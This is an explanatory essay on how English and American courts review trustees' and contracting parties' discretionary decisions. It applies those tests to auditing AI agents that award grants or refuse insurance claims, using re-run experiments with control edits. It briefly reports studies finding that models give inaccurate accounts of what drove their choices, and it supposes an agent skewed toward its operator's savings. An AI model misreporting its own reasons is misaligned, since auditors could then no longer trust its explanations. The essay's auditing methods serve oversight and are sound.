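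Professional trustees can make the same mistake. Lord Walker suspected that some offshore trustees come close to treating "unquestioning obedience" to the settlor as their main duty. Trustees must always take the settlor's wishes into account, but they must make the decision themselves. They also may not delegate the decision to experts unless the trust deed allows it.

English law also does not let trustees commit themselves in advance to a particular use of a discretion, because when the time came they would be keeping a promise instead of deciding on the facts. If Ruth's trustees promised the eldest grandchild £20,000 a year for ten years and the youngest fell ill in the third year, they could not respond properly.

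Decision-makers may have a policy, provided they are willing to depart from it. Grampian, the trustee that moved $402 million out of one widow's reach, had resolved in 2003 to pay nothing from that trust "for the time being" unless circumstances changed or something unforeseen happened. Burrows and Rose record that the Bahamian courts still found Grampian had an open mind when it later moved the money.

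Other trustees do make a decision, but consider the wrong things. In *Klug v Klug* (1918), a mother who was a trustee refused to release money to her daughter because she disapproved of the daughter's choice of husband. The court overrode her, since she had not considered whether the payment would benefit her daughter. Lord Walker calls this kind of fault inadequate deliberation, meaning that trustees act within their power but fail to consider properly what matters.

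### The rule that let trustees undo their mistakes

For about twenty years, English judges were generous to trustees who had overlooked something. The rule they applied took its name from *Re Hastings-Bass; Hastings v Inland Revenue* (1974), in which trustees had moved investments into a new trust to save death duties. Part of the new trust was invalid because it could have tied up the property for too long. The tax authority argued that the whole transfer therefore failed, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It said courts should not interfere with a good-faith decision unless the decision was unauthorised, or the trustees clearly would not have made it if they had considered the right things.

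In *Mettoy* (1990), a judge turned that remark into a positive rule. The pension trustees of Mettoy, a model-vehicle maker close to collapse, had signed new scheme rules without noticing that one rule gave the employer, instead of the trustees, the power to use any surplus to improve pensions. The judge asked what the trustees had a duty to consider, whether they had failed to consider it, and what they would have done if they had considered it. He let the new rules stand, because the employer would have to use the power as a fiduciary and the trustees might not have objected.

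From about 2000, people used the rule mainly to escape tax bills. In one case, a leading barrister had advised an Isle of Man trustee not to sign a deed until the tax year was over. On 1 April 1998 a solicitor faxed the trustee the deed and suggested signing it "on Friday". The trustee signed that Friday, 3 April, a few days too early, so the tax scheme failed. The court applied the rule and undid the deed without deciding whether the trustee had broken any duty.

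*Revisiting Trustees' Decisions* (Pearce, 2014) repeats a common description of the rule as a "get out of jail free card". *Case Comment* (Price, 2013) recalls that Lord Neuberger, a senior judge, compared it to a morning-after pill for trustees with regrets. Trustees were going to court to argue they had done their own job badly, and if they succeeded, the beneficiaries no longer owed the tax.

### Why the Supreme Court required a breach of duty

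*Pitt v Holt* (2013) combined two appeals about bad tax advice. In one, Derek Pitt had suffered severe head injuries in a road accident, and a court had appointed his wife Patricia to manage his affairs. She put his £1.2 million of damages into a discretionary trust on the recommendation of specialist financial advisers, whose report mentioned income tax and capital gains tax but not inheritance tax. The trust immediately owed about £100,000 of inheritance tax. This tax would not have been due if the trust's terms had required at least half of whatever the trustees paid out in Mr Pitt's lifetime to go to him.

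In the other appeal, the trustees of the Futter family's trusts had paid out money believing that earlier losses would cancel the tax on the gains, but their solicitors had overlooked an amendment to the tax legislation.

Since courts normally intervene only when trustees have broken a duty, the Supreme Court held that inadequate deliberation must be serious enough to be a breach. Lord Walker also thought a looser rule would favour beneficiaries too much and make the law less certain. He quoted the legal scholar Charles Mitchell, who had asked why a beneficiary should be able to undo a transaction with unexpected tax costs more easily than someone who had given away their own property.

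Neither Mrs Pitt nor the Futter trustees had broken that duty. They had asked apparently competent advisers and followed their advice. The Futter trustees had thought a great deal about capital gains tax, but the advice they received was wrong. Their lawyers argued that trustees should have a duty to act only on correct advice, but Lord Walker replied that this would require them to be right every time.

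Relying on advice is therefore a defence to a claim that trustees did not deliberate adequately. It does not validate a payment they had no power to make, and it is not available to trustees who never asked for advice they plainly needed.

The Futter family had to pay the tax. The court did undo Mrs Pitt's trust, but under a separate rule about serious mistakes in gifts. People in the Futters' position can sue their advisers, though Lord Walker accepted that they will rarely recover everything.

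Under the new rule, a court may undo a decision if careless trustees never sought advice, but beneficiaries awkwardly have to live with the decision if careful trustees followed bad advice. Pearce points out that trustees may therefore still want to help prove their own breach. He also doubts that the law changed as much as the judges believed, except on professional advice. This is because trustees can commit a breach by failing to consider a relevant factor, which is almost how judges had described the old rule. Jersey and the Cayman Islands responded to the ruling by legislating versions of the old rule.

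### How Grampian decided about Ashley Dawson-Damer

In July 2025 the Privy Council applied *Pitt v Holt* to a far less sympathetic trustee. In 1992 the Yuill family's advisers and lawyers had reorganised what was left of the fortune of George Skelton Yuill, who died in 1917. A quarter went into trusts for the family of his great-grandson George, a quarter into a trust for the family of George's brother John, and half into the Glenfinnan Settlement, a discretionary trust whose beneficiaries included both brothers and their wives. The settlor of the Glenfinnan Settlement was a company called Spey, and the trustee was another company, Grampian.

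John died in a motor-racing accident in 2000. His widow, Ashley, soon fell out badly with the Family Advisers, who were supposed to keep Grampian informed about the family. In 2006 Grampian decided to move 60% of Glenfinnan into new trusts for George's children and their families, and in 2009 it moved most of the rest. About 2% remained for Ashley to fall back on. That share was worth about $6.6 million at the time and $14 million by May 2025. Nobody consulted her, and she did not find out about the transfers until November 2013.

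A senior barrister had advised in 2006 that Grampian must consider all the beneficiaries, including Ashley, and needed enough information to do so. The people who heard this advice apparently never passed it on to Grampian. Grampian knew that Ashley and the Family Advisers were no longer on good terms, but made no real effort to find out about her circumstances. It relied on old information from people it knew were hostile to her, who were themselves relying on newspaper reports. It also failed to consider including her in the new trusts, although the tax savings did not depend on leaving her out.

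The trial judge thought a prudent trustee would have done better. But he also thought Grampian would probably have made the same decision with proper information, and concluded that its failings were not serious enough to be a breach. The Bahamian Court of Appeal agreed.

The Privy Council held that both courts had merged two separate stages.

1. **Was there a breach?** The court compares the trustee's conduct with the standard that the law requires. Whether better conduct would have changed the result is irrelevant here.
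2. **What should follow from it?** The court considers whether the breach affected the decision, and then has a discretion whether to set the decision aside.

At the first stage, Grampian argued that Ashley had never identified any fact it would have discovered by asking. Burrows and Rose rejected this because her current needs and wishes were relevant in themselves, and a trustee without up-to-date information could not have taken them into account. The failure to ask was serious enough to be a breach. Ten Old Square's *James MacDougald writes about trustees duties in Trusts & Trustees* (2025), a summary of an article by one of Grampian's barristers, likewise describes an objective standard of conduct that does not depend on consequences.

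Ashley lost at the second stage. The courts had found that Spey mainly wanted Glenfinnan to benefit the next generation. Ashley was already very wealthy, and Grampian had kept back the 2% against the Family Advisers' advice. The judges concluded that she could not show that Grampian, or any reasonable trustee, would or even might have acted differently with proper information, so both transfers stood.

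The ruling leaves trustees with a practical difficulty. Pollard (2025), in *Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company*, notes that the ruling gives little guidance on why Grampian's efforts fell short. Both sides accepted that failing to consult a beneficiary is not in itself a breach of duty. A trustee needs current information about a beneficiary's finances but does not have to ask her for it, although she is usually the best source.

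In Wilberforce Chambers' *Wilberforce Jersey Conference papers 2026*, Atkinson, Ashdown and Reiser see a different tension. Trustees are supposed to treat the settlor's wishes as one consideration among many and then think for themselves, but here those wishes were the key reason for letting the decision stand. A trustee that reliably does what the settlor wanted is hard to challenge at the second stage, even though too much obedience would be a fault at the first.

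### "Would" or "might"?

Ashley failed on either test, so the Privy Council did not have to choose between them, but the choice could decide other cases. Suppose Ruth's trustees spend £40,000 on the eldest grandchild's pilot training without finding out that the youngest needs expensive treatment, and there is a 30% chance that they would have refused if they had known. A court applying "would" leaves the payment alone because the trustees probably would have made it anyway, while a court applying "might" could set it aside.

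Ashley's barrister argued for "might" because a discretionary beneficiary has a right to proper consideration. A trustee that has denied it should normally have to decide again, unless something compelling would have led any reasonable trustee to the same result. The textbook writer Graham Virgo adds that "would" is a very difficult hurdle for someone who has already proved a breach. The trustees also know far more than the beneficiary about how they reached the decision.

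Another scholar, Francis Ng, prefers "would". He thinks it is clearer, and finds it hard to see why a court should undo a transaction when the breach probably made no difference. Other family members may also have relied on the payment.

In *Pitt v Holt*, Lord Walker declined to choose between "would" and "might". He thought judges could sometimes use "would" for family trusts and "might" for pensions, because pension scheme members have contractual rights, but he did not want a fixed rule. The Privy Council later called the question "relevant, but not decisive".

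A third possibility is to keep "would" but make the trustee prove that the decision would have been the same. Wilberforce Chambers describe a recent Supreme Court ruling that put a similar burden on a sheikh who had misappropriated a company's shares. Once the company had shown an immediate loss, he had to prove that it would have suffered the loss anyway. This seems fairer when the trustee holds all the evidence, though losing property is easier to prove than losing the chance of a different decision.

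### Re-running an AI agent's decision

A re-run test can help an auditor decide whether an AI agent would, or might, have acted differently with the right information.

Suppose a university lets an agent award hardship grants. The agent refuses Maya a grant based on last year's income form, although her folder contains a newer letter saying she has lost her job. The log shows that the agent never opened the letter.

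As in *Dawson-Damer*, the auditor should first ask whether the agent's conduct fell below a reasonable standard. Here it did, because the agent had a newer document in the same folder as the out-of-date form. If the university's official income database had been wrong and nothing suggested a problem, the agent would have a defence much like Mrs Pitt's. The university should still correct the refusal, but it should fix the database rather than change the agent.

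The auditor can examine the second stage with a re-run test, which requires the same version of the model and the same instructions, documents and search results. The test proceeds as follows.

1. Repeat the original decision many times without changing anything, to see how much it varies by chance.
2. Add the missing letter and repeat the decision the same number of times.
3. Replace that letter with one of similar length that should make no difference, such as a notice about library opening hours, and repeat again.
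4. Compare the results.

With 200 runs of each version, the results might look like this.

| What the agent sees | Grants | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 20 | 10% |
| File with the library notice | 28 | 14% |
| File with the letter about Maya's job | 130 | 65% |

The letter raises the share of grants by 51 percentage points compared with the library notice. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n* is the number of runs of each version, chance will usually move the difference by no more than about

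$$2\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

which is 8 points here. With only 20 runs of each version it would be 26 points, and the auditor could easily miss a smaller effect.

The agent grants Maya's request in 65% of runs with the letter, so it probably would have decided differently with the letter in the file. If the figure were 30%, we could say only that it might have. But the agent's decisions vary by chance, and it grants the request one time in ten even with the original file, so almost any refusal might have gone the other way. The auditor should therefore ask whether the missing fact made a grant clearly more likely than the control did.

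To test whether an irrelevant consideration affected the decision, the auditor removes it. If Maya's file included a staff note calling her "difficult", the auditor could delete the note or replace it with a neutral one of the same length. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses both methods. For some questions it removes one fact at a time from a list of evidence, and for others it can replace a whole paragraph with a sentence saying the paragraph contains nothing relevant. It then repeats the question with a very short prompt, to limit the influence of earlier instructions. An auditor of a real decision should keep the agent's full instructions, because shortening them as well would change two things at once.

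Giving the agent the letter doesn't show how often it would have found the letter itself. To measure that, the auditor has to rerun the task from the beginning and count the runs in which the agent opens the letter. An agent that opens the newest document in only 30% of runs has a problem that will affect other students, even if the letter would have made no difference to Maya.

### How models respond to relevant and irrelevant details

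An experiment by Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, suggests that the library notice is essential. They gave the model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions about patients and then changed each patient's gender. The model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without that comparison, the first result would look like a serious bias.

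They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice in which changes in gender and writing style had seemed to influence models. Two Llama models decided whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to visit a clinic, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. Only five of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing a similar amount of text. All five were on the smaller model and involved exclamations and other colourful language.

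Rerunning the model on unchanged text would have been a misleading control on its own. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the targeted change had a larger effect than the model's random variation, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not clearly different from that of a paraphrase. On the question of self-care, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of the smaller model's answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%, so a control should alter about as much text as the change being tested.

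The method can detect real effects. When the researchers changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. The researchers also found a small but clear gender bias when a different model, Qwen3-32B, decided whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the model's odds for "professor" by roughly 40%, but this rarely changed the answer because the model usually strongly favored one option. Gender changes altered the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

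An auditor who counted only changed decisions could easily miss a bias like that, although it might matter in borderline cases. The researchers found it by looking at the probabilities the model gave to each answer. When a company does not reveal these, an auditor has to estimate them by running borderline cases many times.

Most of these models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make real effects harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an effect may exist even if the test cannot distinguish it from the effect of paraphrasing. The 14.1% is evidence of unreliability, which is a separate fault from bias. A patient would still have reason to worry if a diagnosis depended on wording rather than gender.

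Models do better when the irrelevant detail is one of several clearly labelled attributes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted a statistical model to AI models' choices to identify which attribute drove each one. In two versions of a task about drugs that included an irrelevant attribute, that attribute appeared to drive only 1.1% to 1.6% of choices. Maya's folder is messier than a list of labelled attributes, so an auditor shouldn't expect such a low rate there.

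Asking the agent what mattered would take less work, but its answer may be wrong. In a hospital task from the same study, the statistical model correctly predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's new choices, but the attribute GPT-5-mini named matched the statistical analysis only 64.4% of the time. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also found that models give unreliable accounts of what would have changed their decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that models' explanations help predict what they will do in other cases. An auditor could use the agent's explanation to choose which facts to change, and still run the test.

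### What a re-run cannot show

A re-run measures whether a fact affects a decision, but not whether it should. A disability might be a good reason to give Maya a larger grant but a terrible reason to refuse her one. Which facts should count depends on the university's rules and sometimes the law.

A re-run also cannot establish that the agent gave a fact the right weight, because nobody can calculate how much one student's lost job should count against another's rent arrears. The pension trustees in *Edge* successfully argued that a decision-maker with a discretion may choose the weights. Some tests can check weight because their questions have a calculable answer. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), for example, changes a probability in a question and uses code to calculate the new correct answer.

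Changing one fact at a time can also hide a reason that mattered. Suppose the old income form and the note calling Maya difficult would each be enough for the agent to refuse her. The agent would still refuse her if the auditor only corrected the form or only removed the note, so the auditor would have to change both to see an effect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* varies several features together, using examples from real data so that the combinations make sense. Ten facts can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, so the auditor has to choose the plausible ones.

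Sometimes the auditor cannot reproduce the original conditions. The company may have withdrawn the version of the model the agent used, or a website the agent consulted may have changed. Testing a newer model shows what the university's current agent would do for Maya, which is useful to her, but it is weak evidence of why the old one refused.

An unchanged result is the easiest to misread. If the agent still refuses Maya in 90% of runs after reading her letter, the letter may not have been important, or the agent may be ignoring something any sensible person would consider. The Privy Council guarded against this misreading by asking what a reasonable trustee would have done, as well as what Grampian would have done, because a trustee determined to exclude Ashley would have done so however much it knew about her.

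The auditor can make the letter much stronger, for instance by adding that Maya is about to lose her home. If the agent still refuses just as often, it is probably signing whatever the form suggests, much like the trustees in *Turner*. If the stronger letter changes the result, the auditor should show the original file and letter to a few experienced grant officers. If nearly all of them would have given Maya the money, the agent's consistency does not justify its refusal.

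## Was the decision rational, and does a conflict of interest change the test?

Trustees are not supposed to gain from their decisions, but parties to a contract often do. An employer that decides whether a bonus is due, or an insurer that decides whether a claim is honest, saves money each time it decides against the other side. English law allows a contract to give one side this power, but a court may ask whether that side used it rationally.

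### The engineer who disappeared

The UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Ltd* (2015) concerned Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of a BP oil tanker, who disappeared in the mid-Atlantic on 11 May 2009. His contract entitled his widow, Niloufer, to a death benefit of $230,265 unless, "in the opinion of the company or its insurers", his death had resulted from his own wilful act.

BP asked a team of five to find out what had happened and whether its safety systems needed to change. After about four months, the team had ruled out foul play and thought suicide more likely than an accident. It gave six reasons, including emails from his wife that suggested he was worried, lapses in his record-keeping, and a door that someone might have opened during the night. The first draft of its report had not mentioned suicide. Mr Sullivan, general manager of the BP company that employed the ship's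 officers, relied on the final report, made no inquiries of his own and refused the benefit.

The trial judge could not tell how Mr Braganza had died, but he did not have to, because the contract left that question to BP. The courts had only to decide whether BP was entitled to form the opinion it did. Like the trustee in Mr Kerr's case, BP faced a question of fact.

### What "rational" means

Lady Hale, who gave the leading judgment, took the test from public law. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation*, decided in 1947, a cinema company challenged a council that allowed it to open on Sundays only if it kept out children under fifteen. The company lost, but judges still use Lord Greene's account of when a court can overturn a public body's decision. A court can do so if the body considered something irrelevant or left out something it should have taken into account.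 Even if the body considered the right things, the court can overturn a result so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it.

BP argued that only the result mattered when the decision-maker was a party to a contract. Mrs Braganza argued that the court should also examine what BP had considered, and all five judges agreed with her about the test. Lady Hale thought that examining the process was less intrusive, because a judge who concentrates on the result may substitute their own decision.

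She also distinguished rationality from ordinary reasonableness. If a contract requires a "reasonable price", a judge can work out what that price is, and in effect becomes the decision-maker. Under a rationality test, the decision stays with the party the contract gave it to. That party needn't investigate as a court would, and a slight legal error won't matter if the decision would clearly have been the same without it.

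### Why the judges split three to two

The majority, Lady Hale, Lord Hodge and Lord Kerr, held that BP had failed the test. They considered suicide so inherently improbable that Mr Sullivan needed cogent evidence before he could form a positive opinion that it had happened. Lady Hale called the team's six reasons "straws in the wind". Other evidence pointed against suicide. Mr Braganza had seemed entirely normal the night before, and he was a Roman Catholic, for whom suicide was a mortal sin. He also had a good reason to go on deck that morning, since he was due to supervise a repair that depended on the weather.

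Mr Sullivan had also adopted a report written for a different purpose. The team's advice on supporting officers with money worries would have been sensible no matter how Mr Braganza died, but Mr Sullivan was deciding whether to take a benefit away from his widow. Nobody had asked her what the emails meant. BP lost because of what it had failed to consider, and no one suggested that the decision was perverse.

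Lord Neuberger and Lord Wilson applied the same test and thought BP had passed, because an experienced team had investigated thoroughly, reconsidered when Mrs Braganza objected, and explained its conclusion with care. Lord Neuberger thought it "little short of absurd" to require Mr Sullivan to carry out a separate investigation. He also thought the majority had made too much of how improbable suicide was. Something improbable had undoubtedly happened, and an accident was improbable too, since the sea was fairly calm, Mr Braganza was careful, and nobody in BP's fleet had ever fallen overboard from that class of ship.

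This is a point about probability, and it can be written down. If *S* is suicide, *A* is an accident and *E* is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid A)}$$

Suppose one officer in 100,000 takes his own life on a voyage and one in 200,000 falls overboard by accident. Both events are rare, but if an officer has gone overboard, suicide is twice as likely as an accident before any other evidence is considered. Lord Neuberger seems to have the stronger argument on this point, because the rarity of suicide means little unless it is compared with the rarity of the alternative.

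The majority's case was stronger on the evidence. Lord Hodge observed that a man who had been careless at the railings would probably have left no trace, so the absence of any trace is very weak evidence against an accident. BP could also have declined to form an opinion, and would then have had to pay. Even Lord Neuberger accepted that the team would have erred if it had thought it had to choose a cause, or had inferred suicide only by eliminating other causes. Relying on a wife's emails to her husband without asking her about them is also hard to defend.

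Lord Hodge added that judges should examine some decisions more closely than others. A discretionary bonus depends on the employer's assessment of someone's work, and a judge can add little to that assessment. But whether an employee caused his own death is a question of fact, which courts are used to examining. A company of BP's size could also afford legal advice on how to approach the question.

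### Which contractual powers carry the duty?

Lady Hale explained the duty by the conflict of interest that arises when one party decides the rights of both. That party is tempted to favour itself, and the danger is greater where it is also much the more powerful, as employers often are. Varuhas (2017), in *Judicial Review beyond Administrative Law*, reads the duty as a rule that the law imposes to prevent abuse of power, whatever the parties intended. Illsley (2022), in *Braganza*, argues that the law imposes the duty regardless of intention only where the power is one to find or evaluate facts, and that with other powers the duty depends on what the parties to that contract can be taken to have agreed.

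Businesses have had limited success with the duty. The law firm Travers Smith, reviewing ten years of cases, reports that the courts were lukewarm about it and few challenges succeeded. The main obstacle is that the duty applies to a discretion but not to an "absolute right", which a party may use for any reason. Linklaters' *A Decade of Braganza* is a little more encouraging to claimants and describes several cases in which the duty did apply. Mishcon de Reya's *When will a contractual discretion attract a Braganza duty?* (2026) covers a recent refusal to apply it.

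| Power in the contract | Case | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank may call in a loan on three months' notice at its "absolute discretion" | *UBS v Rose*, 2018 | No |
| An airline may take its engines out of a maintenance programme | *Cathay Pacific v Lufthansa Technik*, 2020 | No |
| A board must consent before investors can use an option to buy shares | *Watson v Watchfinder*, 2017 | Yes, and the board broke it by holding no real discussion |
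| A lender may add certain charges | *BHL v Leumi*, 2017 | Yes, and the lender broke it with an arbitrary 15% charge |
| A borrower needs its bank's approval to sell assets | *Macdonald Hotels v Bank of Scotland*, 2025 | Yes, in a narrow form, but the bank complied |
| An aircraft owner may cancel a settlement if the airline defaults | *CIT v SpiceJet*, 2026 | No |

The word "discretion" in a contract is a poor guide to whether a duty exists. The contracts in *UBS* and *SpiceJet* both used it, yet the bank and the aircraft owner owed no duty, while the bank in *Macdonald Hotels* owed one although no wording qualified its right to withhold approval. But Macfarlanes' *Decision to allocate partnership profits had to be taken rationally* concerns a senior partner who recommended how to share out a fund "at his discretion", and there the word meant roughly what it seemed to. Judges have to read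 the whole contract in its setting, which is sensible but makes the answer hard to predict.

*SpiceJet* illustrates the difficulty. SpiceJet, an Indian airline, fell behind with the rent on two Boeing aircraft. The owner, CIT, agreed to end the leases early on easier terms, provided SpiceJet paid what it owed. Any failure to pay allowed CIT to cancel the new agreements and go back to the leases. CIT did so nine months after SpiceJet had returned the aircraft, saying that rent was still outstanding.

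The court held that CIT could decide how patient to be. It saw no relevant conflict of interest, because cancelling would always be bad for SpiceJet and there was nothing to weigh on the other side. That reason is not very convincing on its own, since refusing a death benefit is always bad for the widow too. A better explanation is that BP could refuse to pay only after forming an opinion about a fact, whereas CIT's power depended on whether SpiceJet had defaulted, which a court could decide for itself. After that, CIT had only to choose whether to enforce its rights.

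Some judges would like to narrow the category of absolute rights. Tesco had promised "permanent" extra pay to workers who moved to new sites, and years later it planned to dismiss and rehire them without it. The Supreme Court stopped Tesco in 2024. Lord Leggatt went further than the case required and said there was no conceptual reason why a power to change or end a legal relationship should be free of all constraint. As Linklaters explains, he also thought it irrelevant whether the holder of a power chooses from a range of options or only says yes or no. The majority did not rely on the *Braganza* duty, so lower courts do not have to follow him.

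Wilken (2026), in *A Constraint on or Protection from the Exercise of Contractual Discretions?*, treats the matter as a continuing debate between Lord Leggatt and Lord Sales, and asks where the protection is still justified. In his 2019 lecture on fraud on a power, Lord Sales looked for the limits of a power by interpreting it. His approach may differ little in practice from Lord Leggatt's in a case like Tesco's, because Lord Leggatt also began with the purpose of the promise of permanent pay and used *Equitable Life* as his model.

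### Must a business be fair to the other side?

Illsley objects mainly that contract law and public law have different ethics. A council is supposed to act for the public, but under contract law a company may generally act purely for itself. Clear rules are also a priority in contract law, because people need to know in advance whether they are about to break an agreement. A bank that has to value assets quickly in a falling market cannot know what a judge will later decide it should have considered.

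Commercial judges have been reluctant to review how a party made its decision. In 2016 a court reviewed ExxonMobil's valuation of securities it held under a $250 million financing with Lehman Brothers, but refused to examine the company's process. In a 2019 case, also involving Lehman, the judge worried that a detailed inquiry into relevant factors would encourage challenges and undermine speed and certainty. The duty still had force in the ExxonMobil case, where the court overturned the company's valuation of the vast majority of the securities, according to Travers Smith, which acted for Lehman.

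The usual reply is that the duty doesn't require generosity. In *Macdonald Hotels*, the bank could put its own commercial interests first without having to balance them against its customer's. In a 2018 case about the Royal Bank of Scotland, the Court of Appeal held that a bank with the right to demand property valuations did not have to balance the two sides' interests either. But it could not demand a valuation for a purpose unrelated to its legitimate commercial interests.

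Illsley would keep *Braganza*, but would let courts vary how closely they review a decision only where the power exists for a specific purpose or is a power to find or evaluate facts. That seems about right, because a bank's own interests are a good reason to be impatient with a borrower, but BP's interests had no bearing on how Mr Braganza died.

### How American courts weigh a conflict

American courts have faced the same conflict in workplace benefit plans, where the company that decides a claim is often the one that pays it. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), Firestone had sold its plastics division, and workers who kept their jobs under the buyer asked Firestone for severance pay. Firestone, which ran the plan and funded it with its own money, refused.

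The US Supreme Court, relying on trust law, held that a judge should normally decide such a claim afresh, but should defer if the plan gives its administrator discretion to decide who is eligible or to interpret the terms. An employer can therefore obtain deference by adding a sentence to its plan granting that discretion. The court added that a judge must weigh any conflict of interest as a factor in deciding whether the administrator abused its discretion.

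The Supreme Court explained how to weigh a conflict of interest in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008). Wanda Glenn, who worked for Sears, had a serious heart condition. MetLife both decided and paid claims under the Sears disability plan. It encouraged her to tell the Social Security Administration that she could not work, and received most of the money when the agency agreed. MetLife then stopped her disability benefit, saying she could do a desk job.

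The court held that MetLife had a conflict because it both decided claims and paid them. MetLife was still due deference, but a judge had to weigh the conflict with everything else, and it could decide a close case. The conflict should count for more if an insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less, perhaps almost nothing, if the insurer keeps its claims staff apart from people concerned with its finances or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. Chief Justice Roberts agreed that Glenn should win, but he would have counted the conflict only where there was evidence that it had affected the decision.

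Courts in both countries thus treat a conflict of interest as a reason to look more closely, but they consider it at different points. In England it helps explain why a party to a contract owes the duty. Under *Glenn* the duty already exists, and the conflict affects how much benefit of the doubt the judge gives the decision-maker.

### Who is the "reasonable decision-maker" when a machine decides?

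A phone insurer's terms might let it refuse a claim if, in its opinion, the customer staged the loss, and the insurer might leave that opinion to an AI agent. Suppose the agent detects that people who stage losses tend to type their claims in a particular rhythm. No claims handler would have spotted this, because a completed form doesn't show the rhythm in which it was typed.

"No reasonable decision-maker" can't mean no experienced claims handler working unaided, because the agent would then fail the test whenever it discovered something new. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Expert commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. A reviewer who asked only whether a good player would have made the move would have rejected it. A game of Go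 ends with a score, however, whereas the insurer may never find out whether a claim it refused was genuine.

An auditor could also compare the agent with other AI agents. This would identify an agent that behaves unusually for an AI, but different models learn from much of the same material and may share the same mistakes, as twelve claims handlers trained by one manager might. The standard would also shift whenever developers released new models, even though customers would still be entitled to the same treatment.

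It makes more sense to ask whether a competent person, shown the pattern and the evidence for it, could accept the decision. Lord Sumption, in an earlier judgment that Lady Hale quoted, said that rationality requires "some logical connection between the evidence and the ostensible reasons". People can often check a connection they would never have found themselves. If the typing pattern still separates staged claims from genuine ones in cases the agent has not seen, it is evidence even if it looks odd.

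Evidence may still be too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose that 1% of claims are staged, and that the typing pattern appears in 90% of staged claims and 5% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 90 staged claims and 495 genuine ones would show the pattern, so only about 15% of the claims showing it would be staged.

| | Pattern present | Pattern absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
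| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 claims with the pattern are staged, or about 15%. An agent that refused all of them for that reason alone would be wrong about 85% of the time, even though a staged claim is 18 times as likely to show the pattern as a genuine one. To make staging more likely than not, the agent would need evidence more than 99 times as likely in a staged claim as in a genuine one. To that extent, the majority in *Braganza* was right that an improbable event needs cogent evidence. The agent could sensibly treat the typing pattern as a reason to ask the customer for more information, which Mr Sullivan never did with Mrs Braganza.

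Some patterns should be ignored even if they are accurate. Someone with a tremor may type in the same irregular rhythm as someone inventing a story, and the insurer may have promised, or the law may require, that a disability will not count against a customer. An auditor has to decide what is relevant before checking the agent's accuracy. Human comparison groups are useful for this, because experienced claims handlers and disabled customers will recognise an unfair ground for refusal even if they could not have detected the pattern.

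Looking at the outcome rather than the process would be a poor rule for auditing the phone insurer, even if its customers agreed to let a machine decide, because the insurer wrote the terms and chose the agent. Nobody in *Braganza* called BP's conclusion perverse, so Mrs Braganza would probably have lost if the court had looked only at the outcome. According to Burges Salmon, Christopher Charlton suggested at a 2025 disputes conference that a legal challenge would probably focus on the outcome rather than the process if both parties had agreed to use an automated system. That is plausible for two banks that chose a valuation program together.

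### Testing an agent whose operator gains

The phone insurer saves money whenever its agent finds that a loss was staged. The agent keeps none of that money, but the insurer wrote its instructions and may have chosen the past decisions it learned from. Either could make the agent more likely to refuse claims.

*Glenn* suggests that, before testing anything, an auditor should check whether the agent's instructions mention a target for total payouts and whether the staff who adjust the agent are also responsible for the claims budget. The auditor should also find out how the insurer follows up on the agent's mistakes. If the insurer investigates every staged claim the agent paid but never revisits the genuine claims it refused, each round of corrections will probably make the agent more likely to refuse claims.

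The auditor can then re-run borderline claims to test whether the insurer's interest affects individual decisions. One version adds a note that another company will reimburse the insurer in full, and the control version adds a note about a new office address. The results might look like this.

| What the agent sees | Share of claims refused as staged |
|---|---|
| Original file | 31% |
| File with the note about the office address | 30% |
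| File with the note that another company will pay | 12% |

Whether a customer really lost a phone doesn't depend on who pays, so a gap of 18 percentage points between the two notes is strong evidence that the agent takes the insurer's interest into account. The same gap would mean much less if the agent were deciding how large a goodwill payment to make. A company may consider the cost to itself when making such a payment, just as the bank in *Macdonald Hotels* could consider its own interests when deciding whether to approve a sale.

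Even if the test finds no gap, the agent may still unfairly favour the insurer. If it learned from the decisions of an overly suspicious claims department, it may refuse 31% of the claims regardless of who pays. To detect that, the auditor needs claims with known answers, such as 200 that later evidence proved genuine and 200 that customers admitted staging. Suppose the agent refuses 40 of the genuine claims and pays only 10 of the staged ones. This imbalance favours the insurer, but it may have an innocent cause, since people who admit staging a loss may have told unusually unconvincing stories.

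The auditor could give the same 400 files to experienced handlers who work for neither the insurer nor its customers. If they also refuse about 40 of the genuine claims, the files are probably just difficult. If they refuse only 12 and catch as many of the staged claims as the agent did, the insurer should reopen the agent's past refusals, including those that no customer challenged.

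## What must the decision-maker be able to show?

The courts could find fault with BP's opinion about Mr Braganza's death because they had the investigators' report and knew who had relied on it. A trust's beneficiaries often have nothing comparable to read, because English law has for more than 150 years let trustees refuse to explain how they used their discretion.

### Why trustees can keep quiet

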